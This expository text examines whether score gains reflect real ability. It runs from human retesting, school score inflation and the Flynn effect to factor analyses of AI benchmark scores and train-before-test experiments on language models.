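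In 2006 the psychologist Thomas Coyle found that students' first test scores were related to their college grades and to other measures with high g loadings, but the changes between their first and second scores were not. Students who improved a lot did no better on these measures than students who barely improved.

This is what one would expect if people who retake the test get better only at the test, but changes in scores are also very noisy. Suppose that luck accounts for 10% of the variation in each score and that first and second scores correlate at 0.85. Luck then accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the changes. If real improvement correlated at 0.30 with grades, the observed correlation would be only about 0.17, which a small study could easily miss. Coyle's comparison also could not detect an increase in ability that was the same for everyone, because it looks only at whether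 people who improved more had better grades.

When students have taken an admission test several times, a college can average their results or combine their best score on each section. ACT (2020), which owns one of these tests, reports that the combined best scores predicted first-year grades at least as well as the other methods. This seems to be evidence that gains on later attempts did carry over, since one might expect the best scores to predict worse if the gains reflected no added ability. But students who keep retaking a test may be unusually persistent, and persistence helps with grades too. Colleges can therefore have good reason to use the best scores even if retaking the test made nobody more able.

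### Audit tests in schools

Many American states and districts judge schools by their pupils' test results, and scores often rise in the first few years after this begins. To find out whether pupils have learned more, researchers can use audit testing, which means giving them a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. If pupils have learned more of the subject, they should do better on both tests. Score inflation is the part of the gain that appears only on the first test. Testing AI models on newly written benchmarks is based on the same idea.

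*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an audit in a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial test, labelled Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade. Because the pupils took the tests in spring, 3.7 was also the national average.

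| Year | Test | Median school's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, first year of official use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, fourth year of official use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given again by the researchers | 3.83, or 3.7 on newer norms |

The district's figures showed mathematics scores rising by six months of schooling in three years, with the median school well above the national average. On Test C, scored against norms about as recent as those for Test B, the median school was exactly average. Its score had also fallen by about four months of schooling since 1986 on the same test and norms. Both results make sense if teachers prepared pupils for whichever test was in use. Schools would then have improved on Test B after 1987 and lost whatever advantage they had built up on Test C.

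Pupils might also have done worse on Test C because it didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel version of Test B, with different questions in the same style. This group scored within one month of the official results, so lack of effort probably explains little of the gap. The result also suggests that pupils had not simply memorized the official questions, although practice could have hidden a small effect of low effort or memorization. Changes in the schools' intake do not explain the drop either, because the share of minority pupils hardly changed on average.

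The same pattern appeared among pupils who took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In the same schools, score inflation was smaller in vocabulary (48th on Test B and 35th on Test C) and smallest in reading (42nd and 38th).

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified. This makes the results hard for others to check, but Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognized.

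Pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared scores on this test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which outside staff give to a sample of pupils and which has no consequences for them or their schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 SD for white pupils and by up to 0.49 SD for black and Hispanic pupils. On the NAEP, they rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for pupils of colour.

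If the national test measures reading fairly, about 40% of white pupils' gain on the state test carried over to it, as did perhaps 30% of the gain in the group that improved most on the state test. Even these figures may overstate the Texas programme's effect, because reading scores rose nationwide. In Texas, only white pupils improved more than their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.08 SD.

In mathematics, by contrast, Texan fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, although their gains on the state test were larger still. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that another team at the same research institute, RAND, had celebrated Texas's progress on the national test shortly before Klein and colleagues published their doubts. The two teams' conclusions conflict less than the headlines suggested, since pupils can make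 real progress in mathematics that is smaller than their state test gains imply.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test. School averages should correlate more strongly, because averaging removes much of the luck in individual scores, and the averages on the three other tests correlated with each other at between 0.71 and 0.88. But the school averages on the two mathematics tests correlated at only 0.02.

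If some schools drilled their pupils for the state test much more than others, that could change the ranking of schools while leaving the ranking of pupils within each school mostly intact. Matrix coaching has a similar effect when only some applicants receive it. But the pattern may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was only 20 schools from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from it.

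An audit of this kind checks whether gains carry over between closely related tests, in this case from one mathematics test to another. A pupil who has properly learned fractions should pass even without improving at anything else. A pupil can also learn something useful and still fail the audit, because the two tests may cover different parts of the subject.

### What schooling improves

People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but part of the reason is that able children tend to stay longer. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, describe a Norwegian reform that helps separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers used the test scores of more than 100,000 conscripts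 to estimate that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points. Estimates across the research range from about 1 to 5 points a year.

To find out what schooling improves, Ritchie and colleagues studied 1,091 people born in 1936, mostly from around Edinburgh. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at age 11, before they differed much in how long they had spent at school, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. Ritchie and colleagues compared three models, each of which took account of the childhood score:

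- education is linked to the tests only through g
- education is linked to g and also directly to some tests
- education is linked directly to individual tests and not to g

The model without a link from education to g fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In that model, education was directly linked to seven of the ten tests. An extra year of education was associated with a gain of about 0.8 to 2 IQ points on each, with the largest gain on remembering a story. Education had no detectable link to the other three tests, which involve holding a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

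These results are strong evidence that schooling does not raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's g loading, but weaker evidence that it leaves g unchanged. A model with a direct link from schooling to every test can always reproduce a rise in g as a set of gains proportional to the loadings, and it can fit uneven gains as well. The three models also fit almost equally well overall, with comparative fit indices of 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966. The three tests without a link are the best reason to doubt a general gain, since a rise in g should have raised scores on those too.

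Other results that Ritchie and colleagues cite also suggest limited transfer. Among the same Scots, longer schooling went with higher IQ scores but not with faster reactions. In a study of schoolchildren, school quality affected scores in mathematics and English but not in reasoning, working memory or processing speed. But the wider research has found benefits of schooling in every broad category of ability studied, so it is unlikely that schools raise IQ only by teaching facts and vocabulary. These benefits can still be very uneven, so they don't show that g has risen.

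The Scottish study is limited by the gap of almost six decades between its two rounds of testing, during which a general benefit could have faded. Ritchie and colleagues also had only one childhood test to measure initial ability. They regard gains in memory or reasoning as valuable whether or not g has changed.

### Everyday signs of the Flynn effect

The national tests that Klein and colleagues used in Texas also provide a rough check on whether the Flynn effect carried over to reading and mathematics. According to Flynn, American fourth and eighth graders improved between the early 1970s and about 2000 by the equivalent of almost 4 IQ points in reading and almost 7 in mathematics. Twelfth graders barely improved in reading and did not improve in mathematics.

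IQ scores rose by about 9 points over three decades. If the whole rise had been in g, scores on a school test with a g loading of 0.7 should have risen by about 6 points. The younger pupils' results are close to that, but better teaching of basic reading and arithmetic could have produced them without any rise in g. The twelfth graders' results are harder to reconcile with a large rise in g.

Flynn's explanation is that children now master the basics earlier but then get no further than their parents did. On the Wechsler children's test, general information scores did not rise between 1972 and 2002, and vocabulary scores rose only slightly, so older pupils were no better prepared for adult books. He thinks children also learned to calculate sooner but did not get better at working out which calculation a problem requires. For example, if four toys cost six dollars, a child has to see that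 finding the price of seven takes a division and then a multiplication.

Everyday competence did not rise noticeably either. Flynn cites the Vineland scale, which measures how well people cope with ordinary life. Children aged 7 to 18 did no better on communication and social skills than a sample from 1984, and did worse on daily living skills, partly because some items, such as hemming clothes, were obsolete. This fits his view that earlier generations were not intellectually disabled, even if their scores on modern norms would imply that they were. The scale is less informative about gains among people of average or high ability, because psychologists use it mainly to identify people who have trouble coping.

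Flynn also notes that Raven's matrices scores rose a great deal over the generations while scores on Wechsler's arithmetic subtest barely moved. Both tests have high g loadings, which encouraged the idea that practice at one would help with the other, and many American schools have taught matrix-type problems since 1991 in the hope of improving mathematics. He compares the two skills to sprinting and the high jump. Athletic people tend to be good at both, but someone who trains only for sprints will not necessarily jump higher. The score trends are not experiments, so they can't rule out a small benefit from practice, but a large one should have been visible.

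There is less direct evidence of improvement outside the tests. Flynn thinks the shift to abstract reasoning has made people better at solving new problems on the spot. This is plausible, but his main evidence is the pattern of the test scores themselves. Economies and technologies have advanced, but knowledge and tools accumulate, so some of this progress would have happened even if each generation had reasoned no better than the last.

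### The dispute over "hollow" gains

Jensen called the gains between generations "hollow" because they were not largest on the tests with the highest g loadings. Linda Gottfredson, an American professor of education, defends a similar view in *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007). She describes g as a general capacity to learn and reason on almost any task, and compares IQ tests to thermometers, which measure heat but are not heat themselves. On this view, if IQ scores rise and g does not, people have not become more intelligent.

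Gottfredson is right that changes in average scores are not evidence about the correlations that define g. Flynn was therefore wrong to argue that the uneven gains show mental skills becoming independent of g. But her claim in 2007 that there was no evidence of a rise in g was rather strong, since Wicherts and colleagues had already found gains in several broad abilities, although these were narrower than g.

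The "hollow" argument is most convincing about prediction. An IQ score is useful largely because it predicts results on other tests and at school. If Similarities and Arithmetic correlate at 0.5, we would expect someone who scores 24 points higher than another person on Similarities to score about 12 points higher on Arithmetic. Between generations, however, the 24-point gain on Similarities came with a gain of only about 3 points on Arithmetic. We therefore can't assume that a gain between generations brings the same advantages as an equal difference between two people living at the same time.

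Gottfredson suggests that reaction times could show whether g has risen, because milliseconds, unlike IQ points, have a true zero and equal units. But few comparable measurements exist from earlier generations. Even with good records, researchers would have to decide whether faster reactions reflected a change in g or more practice with buttons and screens.

Other psychologists don't accept that intelligence is the same thing as g. Giangrande and colleagues regard g as a useful statistical index, and they consider theories that don't treat it as a cause, such as mutualism, as plausible as those that do. If they are right, people can become more intelligent in some ways without gaining proportionally on every test. They suggest that because modern societies reward specialization, better conditions improve all abilities somewhat and a few much more.

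This answers the claim that gains outside g cannot, by definition, be gains in intelligence, but it doesn't make those gains more useful for prediction. If g is only a summary of many skills, a rise in some of them doesn't show that the others have risen, so a researcher still has to check each one.

In *The g beyond Spearman's g*, Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen (2014) applied Jensen's method to conditions that everyone agrees are harmful. They compared healthy people with people affected by iodine deficiency, prenatal cocaine exposure, fetal alcohol syndrome or traumatic brain injury. All four conditions substantially lower test scores, but the correlations between each subtest's g loading and the size of its deficit ranged from −0.23 to +0.12 and averaged zero. By Jensen's standard, the damage would be as hollow as the Flynn effect. Some samples were small, with only two studies of cocaine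 exposure and 196 people in the six studies of iodine deficiency, but the brain injury result rests on 14 studies and 629 people.

These correlations have two possible readings, and both weaken Jensen's argument. Brain injury may lower g without the method of correlated vectors detecting it, in which case the method can't show that g stayed constant during the Flynn effect either. Or brain injury may mostly damage abilities outside g, in which case those abilities clearly matter.

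But the comparison doesn't show that the Flynn gains are valuable. Gains from watching a short video about matrix rules would also be out of proportion to the tests' g loadings, and few people would expect those gains to change anyone's life. We know a brain injury matters because the injured person may struggle at work and at home, whatever their pattern of test scores. For most of the rise in matrix scores, researchers have no comparable evidence of what people can now do that their grandparents couldn't.

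## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

Several research groups have found a general capability factor in language models' benchmark scores. But researchers disagree about what the factor consists of, and the answer affects how much can be inferred about other benchmarks from a jump on one.

### The positive manifold in models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates from the 3,862 entries, leaving 591 models, and compared these on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

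The choice of tests probably explains some of this strength. Nine of the 12 consisted of MMLU questions, and the three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test counted three times. None of the 12 covered spatial ability. The scores were also unusually reliable, because many benchmarks have hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, higher than in people.

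Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that a model has acquired in training. Gignac and another co-author had argued earlier that the evidence favoured achievement, because an intelligence test requires new problems. Krakauer presents achievement as the conclusion of the 591-model study, which overstates what the study concluded. Achievement need not be narrow, since a model that has learned a great deal about many subjects has a broad capability.

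Later studies also found a strong first factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative task.

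These percentages depend on which tests a study includes and how many, so they do not show that the general factor is growing stronger. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the largest component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. With correlations of 0.5, the share is 63% for four tests but 54% for 12.

A benchmark can also fall outside the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, including matrix puzzles presented as images. Scores on the image puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This would differ sharply from people, whose matrix scores are closely related to g. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to +0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial.

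### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a more varied set of benchmarks, drawn from the 39 that the research group combines into a single capability index. Some require a model to operate a computer, play a game or interpret video. The paper uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. This sum, called the first component, captures about half of the variance.

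The second component is much smaller, and barely larger than expected from random data. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as office work and operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on programming and on models that carry out tasks independently.

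Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

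Scores on different benchmarks could correlate strongly whether models have a general ability or only separate skills. Suppose that mathematics, law and translation are completely separate skills, and that a rich laboratory pays for extensive training in all three while a poor one pays for little in any. The three scores will correlate strongly across laboratories, but another month of mathematics training will not change the rich laboratory's law score. Similarly, the positive correlations among human test scores, known as the positive manifold, do not establish that a general ability causes them.

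Epoch AI regards the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence. But they might spend this money even if the training transferred well to other fields, because an insurance customer wants a model that is good at insurance now.

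One way to tell the two worlds apart is to check whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make a collection of unusual tests unrepresentative.

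Epoch AI may also have overestimated the size of the first, general component because of how it handled missing data. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others.

### The role of model size

Some of the correlation between benchmarks may reflect the size of the models. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, because older children do better at all three. The resulting factor would largely reflect age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor models of AI benchmark scores have the same problem, because they leave out the number of parameters, the values that an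 AI model learns in training.

Kearns reanalysed the scores of openly available AI models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The usual factor model produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. This factor disappeared in an alternative factor model, where size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. The alternative fitted the data better after accounting for its complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than a method used by computer scientists that does not allow for measurement error.

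Other studies also find that size has a large influence on scores but does not fully determine them. In the 591-model study, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, or about 29% of the variance. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) links about 40% of the variation in scores to size, using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. Parameter counts leave out the amount of training data, so they may understate the overall effect of scale.

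A factor that tracks model size can still be a real capability, since a larger model may be better at many tasks because it is larger. But researchers can go wrong when they use the factor to interpret a new training method. If most of the correlation between two benchmarks comes from differences in model size, it shows that the two scores rise together when developers build bigger models. A new post-training method doesn't change a model's size, so its gains need not follow the same pattern. The uneven Flynn gains on Similarities and Arithmetic are a human example of this.

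Hardy and colleagues found that increasing a language model's size or changing its post-training does not affect all benchmarks in the same way, and that post-training can raise scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others. They also compared six statistical models of how scores might be related. The one with the best overall results had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, so a score can rise because the general factor, the benchmark's own factor, or both have risen. Some individual questions were still correlated in ways that none of these factors explained.

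### Whether the general factor has weakened

To examine how the factor has changed over time, Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and divided the models into four periods. The main analysis uses MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A second analysis adds GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only two periods had enough data for it.

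| Period | Models with scores on all four benchmarks | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | – |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. Krakauer interprets the drop from 92% to 64% as specialization. During the earlier period, laboratories mostly built bigger models with more data, which improved every score together. Later they turned to different designs and training methods, and models began to differ in what they were good at.

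This may be right, but the figure of 64% is very weak evidence for it. Chance correlations are so large with four models that the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The average correlation between the benchmarks in this period was 0.43, but for a single pair of benchmarks and four models, the 95% confidence interval around that value runs from about −0.91 to +0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual check against random data is impossible with so few models and that a second factor remains unconfirmed.

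The decline in the first component's share of the variance from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, because each period has seven models and the first component clearly exceeds chance in both. But this decline happened before the reasoning models arrived, so they can't have caused it. If all the benchmarks were equally related, the two shares would correspond to average correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. Seven models is still very few, and for any one pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

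A narrower range of models could produce the same decline without any specialization, just as a narrower range of ability weakens the correlations between human tests. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 and the spread of the shared capability is half as large among the next period's models, the correlation falls to 0.69. The 2023 and early 2024 models ranged from Llama 2, the weakest in the five-benchmark analysis, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the mid-2024 models covered a narrower range, that alone could explain much of the drop.

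Saturation has a similar effect. When most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences come largely from luck or faulty questions, and those differences do not carry over to other benchmarks. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%. Average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the best models had less room to pull ahead.

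When Krakauer pools the models instead of separating them by period, the first component of the four-benchmark set stays above 90% throughout. This partly reflects general progress, since old models score low on every benchmark and new ones score high. To remove this effect, the study also subtracts the score predicted by a model's release date from its actual score. The first component of the five-benchmark set then drops from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations remain positive. So a model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark still tends to do so on the others.

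Another argument for specialization is that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the first component is removed. Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, removing the first component pushes the remaining correlations below zero as a matter of arithmetic. With five equally related benchmarks, all of them would be −0.25 even without trade-offs, and the average in the study is −0.24.

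Some pairs of benchmarks depart from that average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. This suggests that one group of benchmarks measures difficult reasoning and another measures more routine calculation and programming. The grouping is tentative because the analysis covers only 19 models. As with human scores, weaker correlations between tests would not show whether average general capability had risen or fallen.

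### Successive Gemini models on the same questions

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to six versions of Google's Gemini from successive generations, as the Dutch army did with its conscripts. They wrote 428 questions for nine subtests, most of them modelled on the Wechsler adult test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the versions.

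| Subtest | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |
| Four tests of remembering and reordering sequences | 39–67% | 89–100% | 100% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasize that the models improved faster on algebra puzzles presented in words than on those presented in pictures, although both versions use the same mathematics. They suggest that the models' design favours language. Scores on the picture puzzles clearly lagged in the middle generations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 puzzles in each format, so the lag doesn't look like a fixed limit of the design.

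Percentages are hard to compare when some subtests start near the maximum. An alternative is the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones). Between the first and last versions, the odds rose about 85-fold on algebra in pictures, 10-fold on visual patterns and only 3.5-fold on finding what is missing. The gains were clearly uneven, although the algebra figure is imprecise because one more mistake by Gemini 3.1 Pro would have halved it.

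The main statistical analysis gives each question and subtest its own difficulty, and each version of Gemini its own overall level. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were about 52 times those of 1.5 Flash. But the analysis assumes that the improvement between versions is the same on every subtest, and therefore that the difficulties did not shift between generations. A test of invariance would have to check that assumption.

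Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could let improvement differ by subtest, as Giangrande and colleagues did by allowing direct effects of birth date. That would measure how uneven the improvement is, but six related models are far too few to estimate how strongly each subtest depends on a general factor. Even a perfect analysis would not isolate the effect of a training method, because successive versions can also differ in size, data and design.

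### The missing test of invariance

No published study appears to have tested whether loadings and intercepts are equal between models built before and after a change in training method. In related work, Sühr and colleagues found that measurement invariance failed between people and language models on a personality test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reanalyses answers to individual questions to study the effect of leaked test material. As its title suggests, rankings can stay the same even when scores are inflated.

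In the closest study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same mathematics questions in 11 languages and the same general knowledge questions in seven. They checked whether questions that were hard in one language were also hard in another. On the mathematics questions, the order of difficulty correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but at only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

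Because a model may be less capable in Telugu than in English, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages, and compared the other questions against them. They found that translation made particular questions easier or harder relative to the anchors. If translation had made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would have shifted too, and the change would have appeared as lower ability.

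Comparing training methods in this way is harder, partly because there are few independent models. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of the same few originals. Suppose a leaderboard has 600 models in 30 families of 20, and 80% of the variation in scores lies between families. An average over all 600 is only about as precise as one over 37 independent models. Haznitrama and colleagues treat 100 models as the minimum for a factor analysis, and an invariance test would need enough models from both before and after the change.

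Many scores are also missing, and not at random. In Krakauer's data, only 42% of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Old models lack results on benchmarks that did not yet exist, and developers often stop reporting older benchmarks for new models. Old and new models, which researchers would most like to compare, therefore have the fewest benchmarks in common.

Even when both groups have scores on a benchmark, the newer models may score too close to the maximum. If every reasoning model solved 95 to 98% of the problems in GSM8K, the benchmark would hardly distinguish between them, and its loading in that group would be close to zero. A test of equal loadings would fail, but only because the questions were too easy. Harder questions could fix this if the older models could still answer some of them.

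The most basic obstacle is that researchers have not agreed how to match older and newer models on ability. Suppose both groups average 60% on a knowledge benchmark, but the newer models score 80% in mathematics and the older ones 50%. Matching the groups on knowledge makes mathematics seem easier for the newer models, while matching them on mathematics makes the knowledge questions seem harder for the newer models. Matching on model size doesn't solve this, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability.

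Psychologists can often use outside information to choose which tests to trust, but people outside an AI company rarely know enough about a model's training data to choose benchmarks this way. Researchers can, however, train one copy of a model with a new method and leave another copy unchanged. Comparing the two rules out differences in size and earlier training, but the new method may still change both general capability and skill at particular tests. To separate these effects, researchers would still need benchmarks they were confident the training had not specifically targeted.

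## Training experiments and newly written tests for AI models

AI researchers can make better-controlled comparisons than the human coaching studies allow, because they can train one copy of a model and leave another copy unchanged. They can also give every model the same preparation before a test, so that none has an advantage from having prepared more.

### Giving every model the same preparation

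In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 base models, which have been through only the first phase of training. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as mixing exam-style questions into the training text. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

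Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors suspected that the newer models had simply practised more on tasks of this kind, even if they had never seen the actual test questions. They checked this in three steps:

1. They collected practice material for each type of task. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions.
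2. They trained every model, old or new, on the same material.
3. They tested all the models again and compared old and new ones at equal computation.

In the equation for test scores, preparation raises a model's intercept on one benchmark. If practice eventually stops helping, enough of it should bring every model to the same intercept, and any remaining difference in scores should come from capability. This procedure is meant to equalize the intercepts, whereas psychologists who compare generations have to check whether they are equal.

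After the extra training, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the training, and some that had scored at the level of random guessing rose by more than ten points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked that the procedure can remove a lead that comes from practice by creating one. They trained copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the unchanged originals, slightly more than the lead of the newer models. After both groups received further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

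At equal computation, the newer models led on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they knew noticeably more. MMLU usually lists four answers and asks for a letter. In the "cloze" format, the model is given only the question, and researchers check which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models led by 6.8 points in the usual format but by less than one point in the cloze format. Two other benchmarks, on school science and common sense, normally use the cloze format, and the newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers rewrote these as multiple-choice tests, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

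The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 solved problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as a format. The older models may have caught up by learning what the newer ones had already learned. If so, the newer models' lead came from practice but was still a real difference in mathematical skill, as in Flynn's example of schools that teach problem-solving. Giving models equal preparation can show that practice explains a lead, but not how broad the practised skill is.

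The procedure also worked less well on some harder benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which offers ten answers per question, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. This may be partly because most of the practice questions had four answers. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

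These comparisons hold computation constant. A newer model that used ten times as much computation as an older one could still be far more capable, and both groups' scores rose steadily with computation even after equal preparation.

### Agreement between benchmarks

If models have prepared for different tests, their rankings will differ from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, studied this by training each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's practice questions. This produced 1,464 trained models.

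They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way on average before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before the training, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

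The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Uneven preparation had apparently hidden part of the general capability factor. Uneven preparation could therefore also contribute to a decline in the first component's share, like the one Krakauer found, even if models had not become more specialized in what they can learn to do.

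To check whether similar training simply makes models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. The base models' ranking on this text before any extra training agreed well with their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. The extra training can't have affected the earlier ranking, so the agreement must partly reflect differences that already existed between the models.

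Those differences may mostly reflect scale. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with the computation used to train them. Kearns raised the same problem about ordinary factor analyses of benchmarks, and equal preparation doesn't solve it.

The rankings also measure how well a model performs after training for a task, which matters most to a company choosing a model to adapt. Someone who uses a model without further training will care more about its original scores. Many developers don't let outsiders train their commercial models, so researchers can't easily repeat the experiment on the strongest systems.

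### Preparing models with reinforcement learning

The practice material can affect the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's score on a set of MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which solved problems it had practised on. They therefore prepared models with reinforcement learning that used almost no outside material. Each model practised first on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. In the second stage, the training rewarded each attempt that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts at the same question.

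Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several published variants given extra training in reasoning. In the published results, the variants led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions and kept a consistent advantage.

A base model's score can greatly understate its skill. One small Llama model solved 0.6% of the MATH problems before the preparation and 40.5% afterwards. A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from one solved problem and its own guesses, so it must already have had most of the skill but failed to use it or to present its answers properly. A variant trained by reinforcement learning had a published score of 50.0% and scored 46.3% after the preparation, so its lead over the base model shrank from 49 points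 to 6.

Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of the MATH problems, without the answers, and the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other. This suggests that such practice, though it looks like cheating, gave the models little advantage on the specific questions they had seen.

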